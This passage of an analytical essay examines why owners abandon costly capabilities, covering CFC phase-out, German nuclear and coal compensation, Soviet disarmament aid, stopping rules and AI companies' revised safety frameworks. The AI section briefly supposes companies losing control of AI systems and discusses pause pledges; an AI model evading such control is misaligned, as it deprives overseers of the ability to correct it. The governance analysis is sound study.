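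One objection is that many of these technologies were unpromising. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, but a useful one was still a distant prospect when President Kennedy cancelled the program in 1961. The cancellation shows that heavy spending doesn't always prevent later restraint, but it doesn't show that a government would give up something that worked.

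Maas acknowledges that some technologies looked unworkable or too expensive, but says historians can also err by assuming that whatever a state gave up must have been useless. He argues that concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion seems to have been decisive in a few cases. He also finds that states have given up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain and offered no profitable use along the way. Few people come to depend on a programme under those conditions, which he considers weaker or absent in AI.

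Another problem with the late cases is that states learn what a weapon is worth while developing it. Suppose 40 of 100 possible weapons will turn out to be valuable. States ban 20 early, before anyone can tell which are valuable, and so stop 8 valuable weapons and 12 poor ones. They develop the other 80, then give up 36 of the 48 poor ones but only 2 of the 32 valuable ones.

Early bans stopped one in five valuable weapons, while late restraint removed only one in 16 of the valuable weapons that remained. Late restraint would still look more common, because governments gave up 38 of the 80 weapons they developed and banned only 20 of the original 100. A list of weapons given up late could therefore make investment seem harmless, because most of them would have lost their value. American biological weapons, Safeguard and South Africa's bombs all fit that description. The battleships of 1922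 fit it less well, because admirals still measured a navy's strength by them.

Nuclear weapons allow a slightly better comparison, because many states have considered the same capability and stopped at different stages. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or pursued, and says most were abandoned. Ten states built their own bombs, and only South Africa has given up its entire arsenal. States have thus stopped before the first bomb far more often than they have disarmed afterwards, as the investment argument predicts. But the states that finished were probably the ones that felt most threatened or most wanted the prestige, and they might have kept their weapons even if the bombs had cost them nothing.

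## Substitutes, compensation and new uses for what was built

Most of the weapons that governments gave up late had lost their value. Owners are less willing to stop when a capability still earns money or keeps people in work, but others can increase what owners get by stopping. They can develop a substitute for the owner to sell, pay the owner for the loss, or find new uses for the plant and other work for its staff. Each of these may also lower K, the political loss to whoever orders the stop.

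### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the stratospheric ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

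DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health, but it opposed controls. It warned that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Consumers turned against CFC sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), and American producers had more plant than they needed.

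By 1985 DuPont had little to lose by giving up CFCs. It still had half of the American market and 27 per cent of the world market, but CFCs brought in $600 million, only 2 per cent of its total sales. Smith puts the after-tax profit on CFCs in the early 1980s at 3 per cent of sales, which would be about $18 million a year on sales of that size.

The substitutes for CFCs were not ready. DuPont had looked for some in the 1970s, spending $3–4 million a year by Smith's account. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a figure of $70 million for the second half of the decade, which is about four times as much per year. DuPont stopped this research in the early 1980s, when new estimates made the danger to the ozone layer look smaller. No customer would pay several times as much for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

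British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported an international limit on CFC emissions and said that substitutes could be on sale in large volumes in roughly five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

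DuPont still refused to stop altogether. On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Its replacement for the main refrigerants, 134a, had not yet passed its safety tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that another promising substitute, a solvent for the electronics industry, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

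### Science, regulation or profit?

DuPont said it had changed its position because of the science. In mid-March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3 per cent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision in the week the company made it. The dates partly support this account, because Heckert had not changed his position after the senators' letter but did so within days of the panel's report.

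New science explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 less well. The company said that year that current emissions posed no immediate danger. Its own scientists had concluded that summer that continued growth in production would cause serious ozone loss, but they also expected new regulation. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. American producers had already lost about 20 per cent of the world market through the aerosol ban, which did not bind their European rivals as a treaty would.

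Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. They report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and that few other companies would be able to make them. But hardly anyone would buy them until governments restricted CFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

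If DuPont had planned all this, it should have been spending heavily on substitutes before it supported the treaty. Smith found that between 1986 and 1988 it spent less than half as much on this research, relative to sales, as the company did on research overall. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for signs that firms had been hiding a breakthrough by comparing American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent after 1987, or by 135 per cent using a different method of comparison. The rise was gradual, whereas firms that had been holding back finished inventions would probably have filed them all at once.

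Dugoua concludes that the treaty caused the research, although it is hard to separate its effect from the effect of the alarming ozone findings six months later using annual counts. Either way, the substitutes resulted largely from restraint. A modest first limit gave firms a reason to develop them, and the substitutes made stricter limits easier to accept. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to move faster.

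Most plausibly, the threat of regulation changed DuPont's position in 1986 and the panel's findings determined the timing in 1988. The prospect of profit explains why DuPont did not fight harder on either occasion. But that profit was far from certain. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, equal to nearly 28 years of profit from CFCs at the earlier rate. Electronics firms switched to cleaning with water, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Congress also taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices.

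Customers could accept expensive substitutes because the chemicals were a small part of the cost of what they sold. If the refrigerant makes up 0.5 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator, a tenfold increase in its price adds only 4.5 per cent to the total. Owners of existing equipment had more to lose, so they wanted a transition slow enough for their machines to wear out first.

A substitute can also create a new commitment trap. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called HCFCs, still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. By 1990 DuPont was telling Congress that refrigeration could not do without them. Another group of substitutes, called HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, so some factories that had already converted once had to convert again.

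### What Germany paid for nuclear power and coal

DuPont could sell its old customers a substitute, but a company that owns a nuclear power station can't do much with it except run it. So when Germany decided to close its reactors, the argument was about money.

In 2002 Germany limited how much more electricity its existing reactors could produce. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, the last at the end of 2022, though the final three ran until April 2023. The power companies called this expropriation and put their losses at about €19 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*.

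The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the law had restricted the companies' property rights without expropriating them, and that some of the losses required compensation. In 2020 it ruled for the Swedish state company Vattenfall, which had complained that the terms for compensation were unclear. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case that Vattenfall had brought in Washington.

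| Company | Payment | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Electricity it could no longer produce |
| RWE | €880 million | Mostly the same, plus some investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Investments made after the extension of 2010 |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | €42.5 million | Investments made after the extension of 2010 |

About €2.3 billion of this was for electricity that the companies could not generate in their own plants, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. The small remainder was for money already spent on work that companies had done in reliance on the extension. The total was about an eighth of what they had claimed, but that doesn't show whether it was fair, since companies have a strong reason to claim too much at the start of a lawsuit.

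Germany negotiated the price of closing its coal plants. Under a law of July 2020 and a contract with the government, RWE is to receive €2.6 billion in instalments until 2030 for closing its power stations that burn lignite, a soft and particularly polluting coal. Germany also planned to pay €1.75 billion to LEAG, which runs lignite plants in the east of the country.

European Union law generally forbids governments to subsidise companies, so the European Commission had to approve the payments. It opened an in-depth investigation in March 2021. In December 2022 Germany submitted a new method of calculating the profits that RWE would forgo. A year later the Commission accepted the €2.6 billion as the minimum necessary. According to Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase-out of coal*, the Commission reasoned that the plants were profitable and that RWE would not leave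 the market without an incentive. The Commission had not yet decided about LEAG.

Environmental groups objected that the payments were too high because the rising price of carbon permits would have closed many of the plants anyway. The objection is sound in principle. Suppose a plant makes a profit of €100 million a year and the government closes it ten years early. The lost profit is €1 billion if the plant would have kept making that much, but only €400 million if carbon prices would have made it unprofitable after four years. The company knows more about its costs than the government does, and it can justify a larger payment by forecasting higher profits.

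Germany agreed the sum in 2020 and left it unchanged when it revised the calculation in 2022, which also suggests that the sum came from bargaining. In RWE's favour, the company had meanwhile agreed to bring its exit from coal forward from 2038 to 2030 without asking for more compensation, even though closing earlier meant giving up more profit. Whether the sum was too high depends mainly on the carbon price in the 2030s, which nobody knew.

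### Dismantled missiles and weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and tens of thousands of specialists whose pay had collapsed. The United States feared that some of the weapons, or the knowledge of how to make them, would be sold. It paid for equipment and contractors to dismantle missiles, submarines and bombers through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed in 1991. By 2012 Lugar's office credited the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroying about 900 intercontinental missiles.

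The money changed less than those figures suggest, because the Soviet Union had already agreed to large cuts in the START treaty of July 1991. The payments mostly covered the cost of carrying out the cuts. Cutting up a submarine safely is expensive, and a bankrupt government might have left it rusting at the quay with its reactor on board.

Weapons uranium can be diluted into fuel for power stations, a new use that paid for itself. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, usually estimated to be enough for about 20,000 warheads. The last delivery arrived in 2013. An asset with a second market keeps some of its value when its original use is restricted, as a data centre might if governments limited only the training of new AI models.

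Finding new work for people was harder. In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research and was meant to create lasting jobs in private companies. The United States had also appropriated $227 million by 2001 for two international science centres with a similar purpose, in Russia and Ukraine, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001).

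By October 2007 the Energy Department's programme had supported 929 projects at about 200 sites. That December, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) concluded that the department needed to reassess the programme. The congressional auditors had sampled projects that paid 6,450 scientists. More than half of these scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. GAO also found that the department had overstated how many private-sector jobs the programme created.

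An earlier GAO review, in 1999, found that the programme had spent 63 per cent of its money in the United States, much of it at the Energy Department's own laboratories. American institutions had thus gained a stake in continuing a programme that was meant to end Russian institutions' stake in weapons work.

These audits show that much of the money missed its target, but they can't show whether the programme made anyone safer. About 3,000 scientists in the 2007 sample did claim relevant experience. If one in a hundred of them would have sold that knowledge abroad without the programme, it prevented 30 sales. It is just as possible that it prevented none, and a payroll audit would not reveal which.

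### When compensation rewards the wrong investment

The main objection to compensation is that people who expect to be paid when a ban comes will invest more readily in things that governments may ban. How serious this objection is depends on what the payment replaces.

In the earlier example, a project costs 10, and after spending 9 the owner learns that it will be worth only 3 and do 4 of harm to other people. If those people pay the owner between 2 and 4 to stop, both sides are better off than if the project is finished, and the owner still loses between 5 and 7. Refunding the 9 already spent would also make the owner stop, but the others would pay more than the harm they avoid, and the owner would lose nothing by having started.

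The effect on the decision to start is easy to calculate. Suppose the owner knows from the beginning that there is a chance q of this bad news, and that otherwise the project will make its expected profit of 5 and harm nobody. If L is what the owner loses after bad news, starting is worthwhile when

5(1 − q) > Lq.

| What happens after the bad news | Owner's loss (L) | Starts if the chance of bad news is below |
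|---|---|---|
| Owner must pay for any harm, so stops | 9 | 36 per cent |
| No payment, owner finishes | 7 | 42 per cent |
| Payment of 3 to stop | 6 | 45 per cent |
| Refund of the 9 spent | 0 | 100 per cent |

The first row is the best outcome for everyone combined, because the owner takes account of the harm. Even without compensation, owners start too many risky projects. A payment of 3 makes this slightly worse, and a refund makes it much worse, because even an owner who is almost certain the project will be banned would start it.

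An owner may even invest in a capability to be paid for giving it up. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A United Nations scheme gave factories valuable carbon credits for destroying the gas. The European Union barred these credits from its carbon market in 2013, amid concern that factories were making more refrigerant so they would have more waste to destroy.

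A government can't solve this by announcing that it will never pay. Once the owner has spent 9, the government gains by paying 3 to prevent harm of 4, whatever it said earlier, and the owner can predict this. A law that makes owners liable for the harm would be more convincing, but only if courts can measure the harm and the owner can afford to pay for it.

### Cut-off dates, phased exits and exemptions

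One remedy is to compensate only for assets that existed before a certain date. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help developing countries comply, has such a rule for HFCs. It supports only factory capacity that existed by 1 January 2020 in one group of developing countries and by 1 January 2024 in the other, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). Governments had agreed to cut HFCs more than three years before the earlier date, so a company could build an HFC production line in 2018, knowing about the agreement, and still qualify for help to replace it.

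These terms were generous because developing countries were still giving up HCFCs, often by switching to HFCs, and might not have signed an agreement that penalised them for it. The fund will also pay some firms to convert a second time. Those firms had done what an earlier version of the treaty encouraged, and if the fund had refused to pay them, others would have learned to wait for the perfect substitute.

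Announcing a future cutoff date for compensation can cause a rush to build. If a government says in January that it will compensate only for plants begun before December, builders have eleven months to start plants that qualify. The cutoff should therefore be no later than the day of the announcement, and preferably the day a sensible investor could have foreseen the restriction.

But people will disagree about when the warning came. For a CFC plant, it could have been the theory of 1974, the ozone hole of 1985 or the treaty of 1987. Choosing an early date would deny compensation to firms that ignored what was then a guess, while choosing a late one would compensate firms that ignored evidence. The date was easier to set in the German settlement, because companies that improved their reactors after the 2010 extension were relying on a law that the same government had just passed. Fukushima,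 a few months later, clearly ended the period in which such reliance was reasonable.

Phased exits give owners time instead of money. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to phase out CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. The public suffers more of the harm during the extra time. If the project in the example were finished, and its value of 3 and its harm of 4 were spread evenly over ten years, closing it after five years instead of immediately would mean the owner lost 1.5 instead of 3, but other people would suffer harm of 2. A long phase-out also gives the owner's constituency more elections in which to reverse it.

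An exemption for existing plants goes further, letting their owners carry on indefinitely while the rule applies to newcomers. This removes most of the opposition to a new law, but it makes old plants more valuable. Suppose an old power station produces electricity for $40 a unit, and a cleaner new one that has to meet the new standard costs $55. The owner will keep repairing the old station, which would otherwise have had to clean up or close. This happened in the United States after the 1970 Clean Air Act set strict standards for new coal plants and spared many old ones, some of which ran for another 40 years. Exemptions also protect established firms from new competitors, so they can strengthen the opposition a later government will face.

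Compensation need not all go to the owner. The Multilateral Fund's list of eligible costs includes dismantling, converting the plant and payments to workers who lose their jobs, as well as lost profit when a factory closes. Money for workers lowers K directly, because they are the ones who vote. It also does less to encourage bad investments, since the workers didn't decide to build the factory.

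### When the owner wants the capability itself

DuPont wanted to sell refrigerants and cared little which ones, and RWE wanted the income from its power stations, so another product or a sum of money could replace what they were giving up. Substitutes, compensation and new uses do not work when the owner wants the ability itself. A government that enriches uranium so that it could build a bomb quickly would lose that ability along with its centrifuges, and paying it for the centrifuges would do little to make up for the loss. South Africa gave up its bombs without payment because it no longer wanted them.

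New uses are especially weak in such cases because the civilian work can preserve the capability. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, and a team of weapons scientists stays together if a foreign government pays its wages. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* summarises a 1999 GAO review, which found that some scientists in the American programme had continued to assist weapons programmes in Russia. The Russian government still wanted nuclear weapons, so civilian grants could add to the scientists' military work without replacing it.

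An owner is more likely to accept an offer that meets the need behind the capability, for example an alliance for a state that fears invasion or a fuel supply for one that wants electricity. But the owner must then rely on someone else to keep the promise. Khamenei's stated objection in 2025 was that Iran would have to ask foreigners for fuel, and cheaper foreign fuel would not have answered it.

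## Stopping rules set in advance

A government that wants to keep a weapon may refuse any compensation for giving it up. But people can also set a stopping rule before they have anything to lose. A stopping rule is a condition under which a programme is to pause or end. For example, a drug company might decide in advance to abandon a medicine unless at least half the patients in the first trial improve.

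The case for setting stopping rules in advance depends on three premises: that people judge a programme better before they have spent money on it, that they can write a condition that later events will clearly meet or fail, and that the rule will hold when the people in charge would otherwise continue.

### What a rule should require

People who write a stopping rule at the start have no spending to regret, no staff to dismiss and no past decision to defend. But they know the least about the project then, which is Collingridge's dilemma, and they are often at their most hopeful. LILCO's board chose a larger reactor for Shoreham before construction began, against the advice of its own vice-president. A board that hopeful would probably have written a lenient rule.

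An early rule can also be too strict. Take the earlier project that costs 10. Before starting, it seems natural to promise to stop if the expected value falls below 10. But once the owner has spent 9, finishing costs only 1. If the project is then worth 8, an owner who obeys the rule throws away a gain of 7. A better rule would take account of the remaining cost. If stopping is free, nothing can be resold and the owner has spent s, the owner should stop if

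V − H < 10 − s

where V is the value of the finished project and H is the harm it will do to other people. As s rises, a disappointing value becomes a weaker reason to stop. A large harm remains a sufficient one, because if H is greater than V, the owner should stop at every stage. Stopping rules are therefore better suited to dangers than to poor returns.

A capability's owner has the most reason to break a stopping rule when the rule concerns a danger, because the harm falls on other people. Writing the rule down doesn't change that incentive.

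### Targets and thresholds

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond more to evidence that their chosen course was failing. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they made the decision rather than by its outcome. Holding people accountable for the outcome tended to make them more committed.

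Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the accountability results in 2021, following the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they used stronger accountability and more participants. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies* lists this as a failed replication. The new experiments tested only accountability, so they leave open whether minimum targets work.

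In a 1997 experiment on new products, managers who committed to their own stopping rule were hardly less likely to persist with a failing product. They distorted the information they received so that the launch looked more successful than it was. The researchers thought managers found it hard to define an accurate rule for such a complex decision. When an informed outside source set the rule, managers distorted the information less and were less inclined to persist. Who writes a stopping rule may therefore matter more than whether a programme has one.

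Even a precise threshold can fail if people with a stake in the result control what goes into the test. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, examines a lender that based its decisions on recorded data alone and rewarded its officers for the volume of loans they made. Officers increasingly entered an application several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans that had needed extra attempts were more likely to default. If an application that should fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing on each independent attempt, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests its own product for danger and may choose which result to report.

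### Changing the decision-maker

An organisation can also give the decision to somebody new. The main field evidence is the bank loan study that Rice described, *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, which counts against the idea that banks were simply dismissing executives whose losses had come to light. But the data cover whole banks, so they don't show whether the departing executives had approved the loans their successors wrote off.

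Executives may also leave because they see trouble coming before it appears in the accounts. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying government-owned banks in India, where chief executives must retire at 60. Across 79 retirements, they compared banks that changed chief executive in a given quarter with similar banks that did not. New chief executives raised provisions for bad loans, relative to income, by 8.5 per cent in their first quarter.

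A change of leader therefore affects decisions but does not always make them more accurate. The extra provisions did predict later bad loans, but lending also fell by about 7 per cent in the transition year. The fall did not come from new chief executives cutting off borrowers whom their predecessors had been propping up. Share prices dropped by 1.7 per cent around the new chief executive's first results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives were protecting themselves from blame for inherited risks they did not yet understand. Self-protection is a poor reason to refuse a good loan, but the same caution would be useful in someone taking over a dangerous programme.

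Expecting a successor can be enough to make people report more accurately. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) found that loan officers who expected the bank to reassign their borrowers wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news in them. But *Costs of Job Rotation*, a later paper on the same practice, reports that rotation can hurt performance when nobody can verify what the officers knew. The bank then cannot tell whether the old or new officer is to blame for a bad loan, so neither has much reason to work hard.

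A newcomer may also be easier to mislead. In an experiment by Brüggen and Luft, summarised by the American Accounting Association, subordinates understated the costs of their projects to win funding. The average gap between what they knew and what they predicted was 5.22 when the decision-makers changed and 3.66 when they stayed. Replacing the person at the top can therefore worsen the tendency of subordinates to soften bad news when they report it.

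Laboratory studies of handovers give mixed results. In the first of two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) found no evidence of an effect that lasts over time, which matters for any programme that comes up for renewal each year. Dunegan tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it.

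*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) suggests why handing a decision to someone new may not curb further investment. People who had made the first choice liked the chosen option more, and this preference explained why they put more into it. Participants who had not made the choice but preferred the same option reinvested about as much. A successor promoted from inside a programme will often share its founder's enthusiasm, so an outsider is a better choice for a fresh decision.

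### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies' safety frameworks are stopping rules for a capability whose worst harms would fall mostly on people outside those companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment to a concrete framework, though one that "will evolve over time" (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level.

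In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet written the measures for the fourth level. It promised to write them before reaching the third, but said they might require assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems. So nobody could say at the time what would count as meeting the rule's condition.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. This version took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the company loosened a requirement just before it had to meet it, which is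 when a stopping rule is supposed to hold.

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards and included the commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that structure with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4.

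Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had argued for the change for about a year, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people had read the old policy as an unconditional promise, which distorted the company's planning. He expected achievable goals to produce more safety work than a promise that might require Anthropic to stop alone.

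The old thresholds had also proved hard to apply. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the company's account of the policy's results. By that account, the policy had led to stronger safeguards at Anthropic, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and influenced laws in California and New York. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. A company can hardly be sure it has crossed a line if experts looking at the same tests disagree about where the line is.

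Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has largely given up firm barriers to releasing a model and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. He says it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Karnofsky's defence answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it also supports Mowshowitz's criticism. If Anthropic could always rewrite the rule, the only deterrent was embarrassment, which did not prevent the rewrite in February 2026.

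### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published as a draft in December 2023, rated models from low to critical for several kinds of danger and allowed further development only if a model's rating, after safeguards, was high or below. The April 2025 version kept two thresholds, High and Critical. Models at High needed adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical needed them during development too. For Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, so it could end the halt by writing that standard and meeting it.

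The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

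Whether a rival's carelessness justifies relaxing one's own rules depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who needs help with a cyberattack can use whichever model refuses least, so once one unprotected model is available, a second equally capable one may add little risk. With accidents inside companies, however, each company adds its own risk. If each of five companies has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. A company that cuts its own chance to zero lowers that total by almost two percentage points, even if the other four change nothing.

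On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out its GPT-6 Astra model reaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The wider release began two days later, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

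Reaching the highest threshold led to restrictions on Astra but did not keep it off the market. This is consistent with the 2025 rule, which required safeguards but did not prohibit releasing a Critical model. It is harder to tell whether the rule made OpenAI more restrained than it would have been anyway, since few companies would want to give everyone a powerful hacking tool. The rule would deserve more credit if OpenAI had written the Critical standard well before Astra approached it, and if outsiders with nothing to gain from the release had judged whether the safeguards met that standard.

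### Past investment, race pressure or learning

Both companies loosened their rules while they were spending heavily, which fits a commitment trap. But rivals were also advancing, and both companies were learning from their first attempts to apply the rules. Any of these could explain the revisions.

Race pressure has the most direct evidence, because both companies made their requirements depend on what competitors do. This is partly a matter of presentation, since the risk of being overtaken by rivals is a more respectable reason to continue than having spent too much to stop. But a company with little invested could reach the same conclusion if it thought its absence would leave the field to more careless developers. Comparing Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies can't separate the effect of competition from that of past investment, because both grew between those years.

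A change in competition would be more informative. If the leading companies accepted the same limits and outsiders checked that they kept to them, the pressure to race would largely disappear, while past spending would stay the same. A company that still refused to stop would probably be protecting its investment, its future profits or its managers. Anthropic's new policy suggests another test. If the company gained a clear lead, judged that its next model posed a serious risk and carried on anyway, it could no longer cite competition as the reason.

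Older companies can also be compared with a newer one that has invested little but faces the same competitors and sees the same safety evidence. If the newer company's stopping rule is just as conditional, past investment isn't needed to explain the conditions in older companies' rules. If its rule is stricter, and it keeps to that rule while its spending is small, past investment becomes a more plausible explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because founders of new companies may be more cautious to begin with, or may promise more because they are further from having to keep their promises.

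A company that changes its rules because it has learned something will tighten some requirements as well as loosen others, usually after a specific finding from a test or an incident. Independent experts should often agree with the changes. The confusion over biological risk is a real lesson of this kind, and it supports rewriting the thresholds. But it doesn't by itself support removing the pledge to pause, since a company unsure whether a model is dangerous could also wait for better tests. The competition clause does give a reason for removing the pledge, so race pressure is the better explanation for the removal. The evidence that past investment played a part is so far only circumstantial.

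### Tying hands and sinking costs

A promise is harder to break if breaking it carries a penalty. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its stated intentions believable. Leaders can tie their hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if they break the promise, for example by making a public pledge that voters will remember. They can also sink costs by spending money at the outset to show they are serious, such as on a base to defend an ally. The state cannot recover that money even if no enemy ever comes.

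Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this distinction to a future in which the United States gains a decisive military advantage from AI. Other governments might attack first if they feared that the United States would use that advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would hold back.

Sinking costs works less well for reassurance than for showing resolve, which was Fearon's purpose. A state that cares more about defending an ally will usually spend more to show it, so spending reveals its resolve. With reassurance, a dishonest state may be willing to spend more than an honest one. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to any state, because it avoids a war, and an aggressive state would gain another 20 by later betraying that trust. The aggressive state will then spend up to 25 to be believed, so it can match any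 amount a peaceful state would spend, which is at most 5. A peaceful state can set itself apart only by doing something that would hurt an aggressive state much more, such as giving up the weapons an aggressive state would need.

Tying hands can succeed where such a payment fails. A penalty of more than 20 for breaking the promise would remove the aggressive state's reason to break it, and a state that kept its word would never incur the penalty. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. Patell and Guest warn that a dominant country might gain so much by using its power that damage to its reputation would be trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

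Intentions can also change. A government may be sincere when it makes a promise, then lose an election or come to want more as its power grows. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and it applies to companies too. Someone can believe that Anthropic was sincere in 2023 and still doubt that a pledge from 2026 will be in force in 2029. Actions that remove an option avoid the problem because they don't rely on anyone's future intentions. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees, but some that they describe depend on technology that does not yet exist.

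Partial reassurance can be enough for rivals. Suppose a foreign government sees a 30 per cent chance that AI can give a country the power to destroy its adversaries, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If American promises halve the last figure, the risk falls to 3 per cent, which might be low enough to make starting a war look worse than waiting.

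Spending can also bind an actor to restraint, by the same mechanism that creates a commitment trap. Suppose a company can sell an unprotected model for 10 but expects to pay 5 in damages, or can spend 6 on safeguards and sell a protected model for 8. Before building the safeguards, it expects to earn 5 from the unprotected model and 2 from the protected one, so it won't build them. Once it has built them, it can't recover the 6, whichever model it sells. The protected model now brings in 8 and the unprotected one still brings in 5, so a company that ignores sunk costs will keep the safeguards on.

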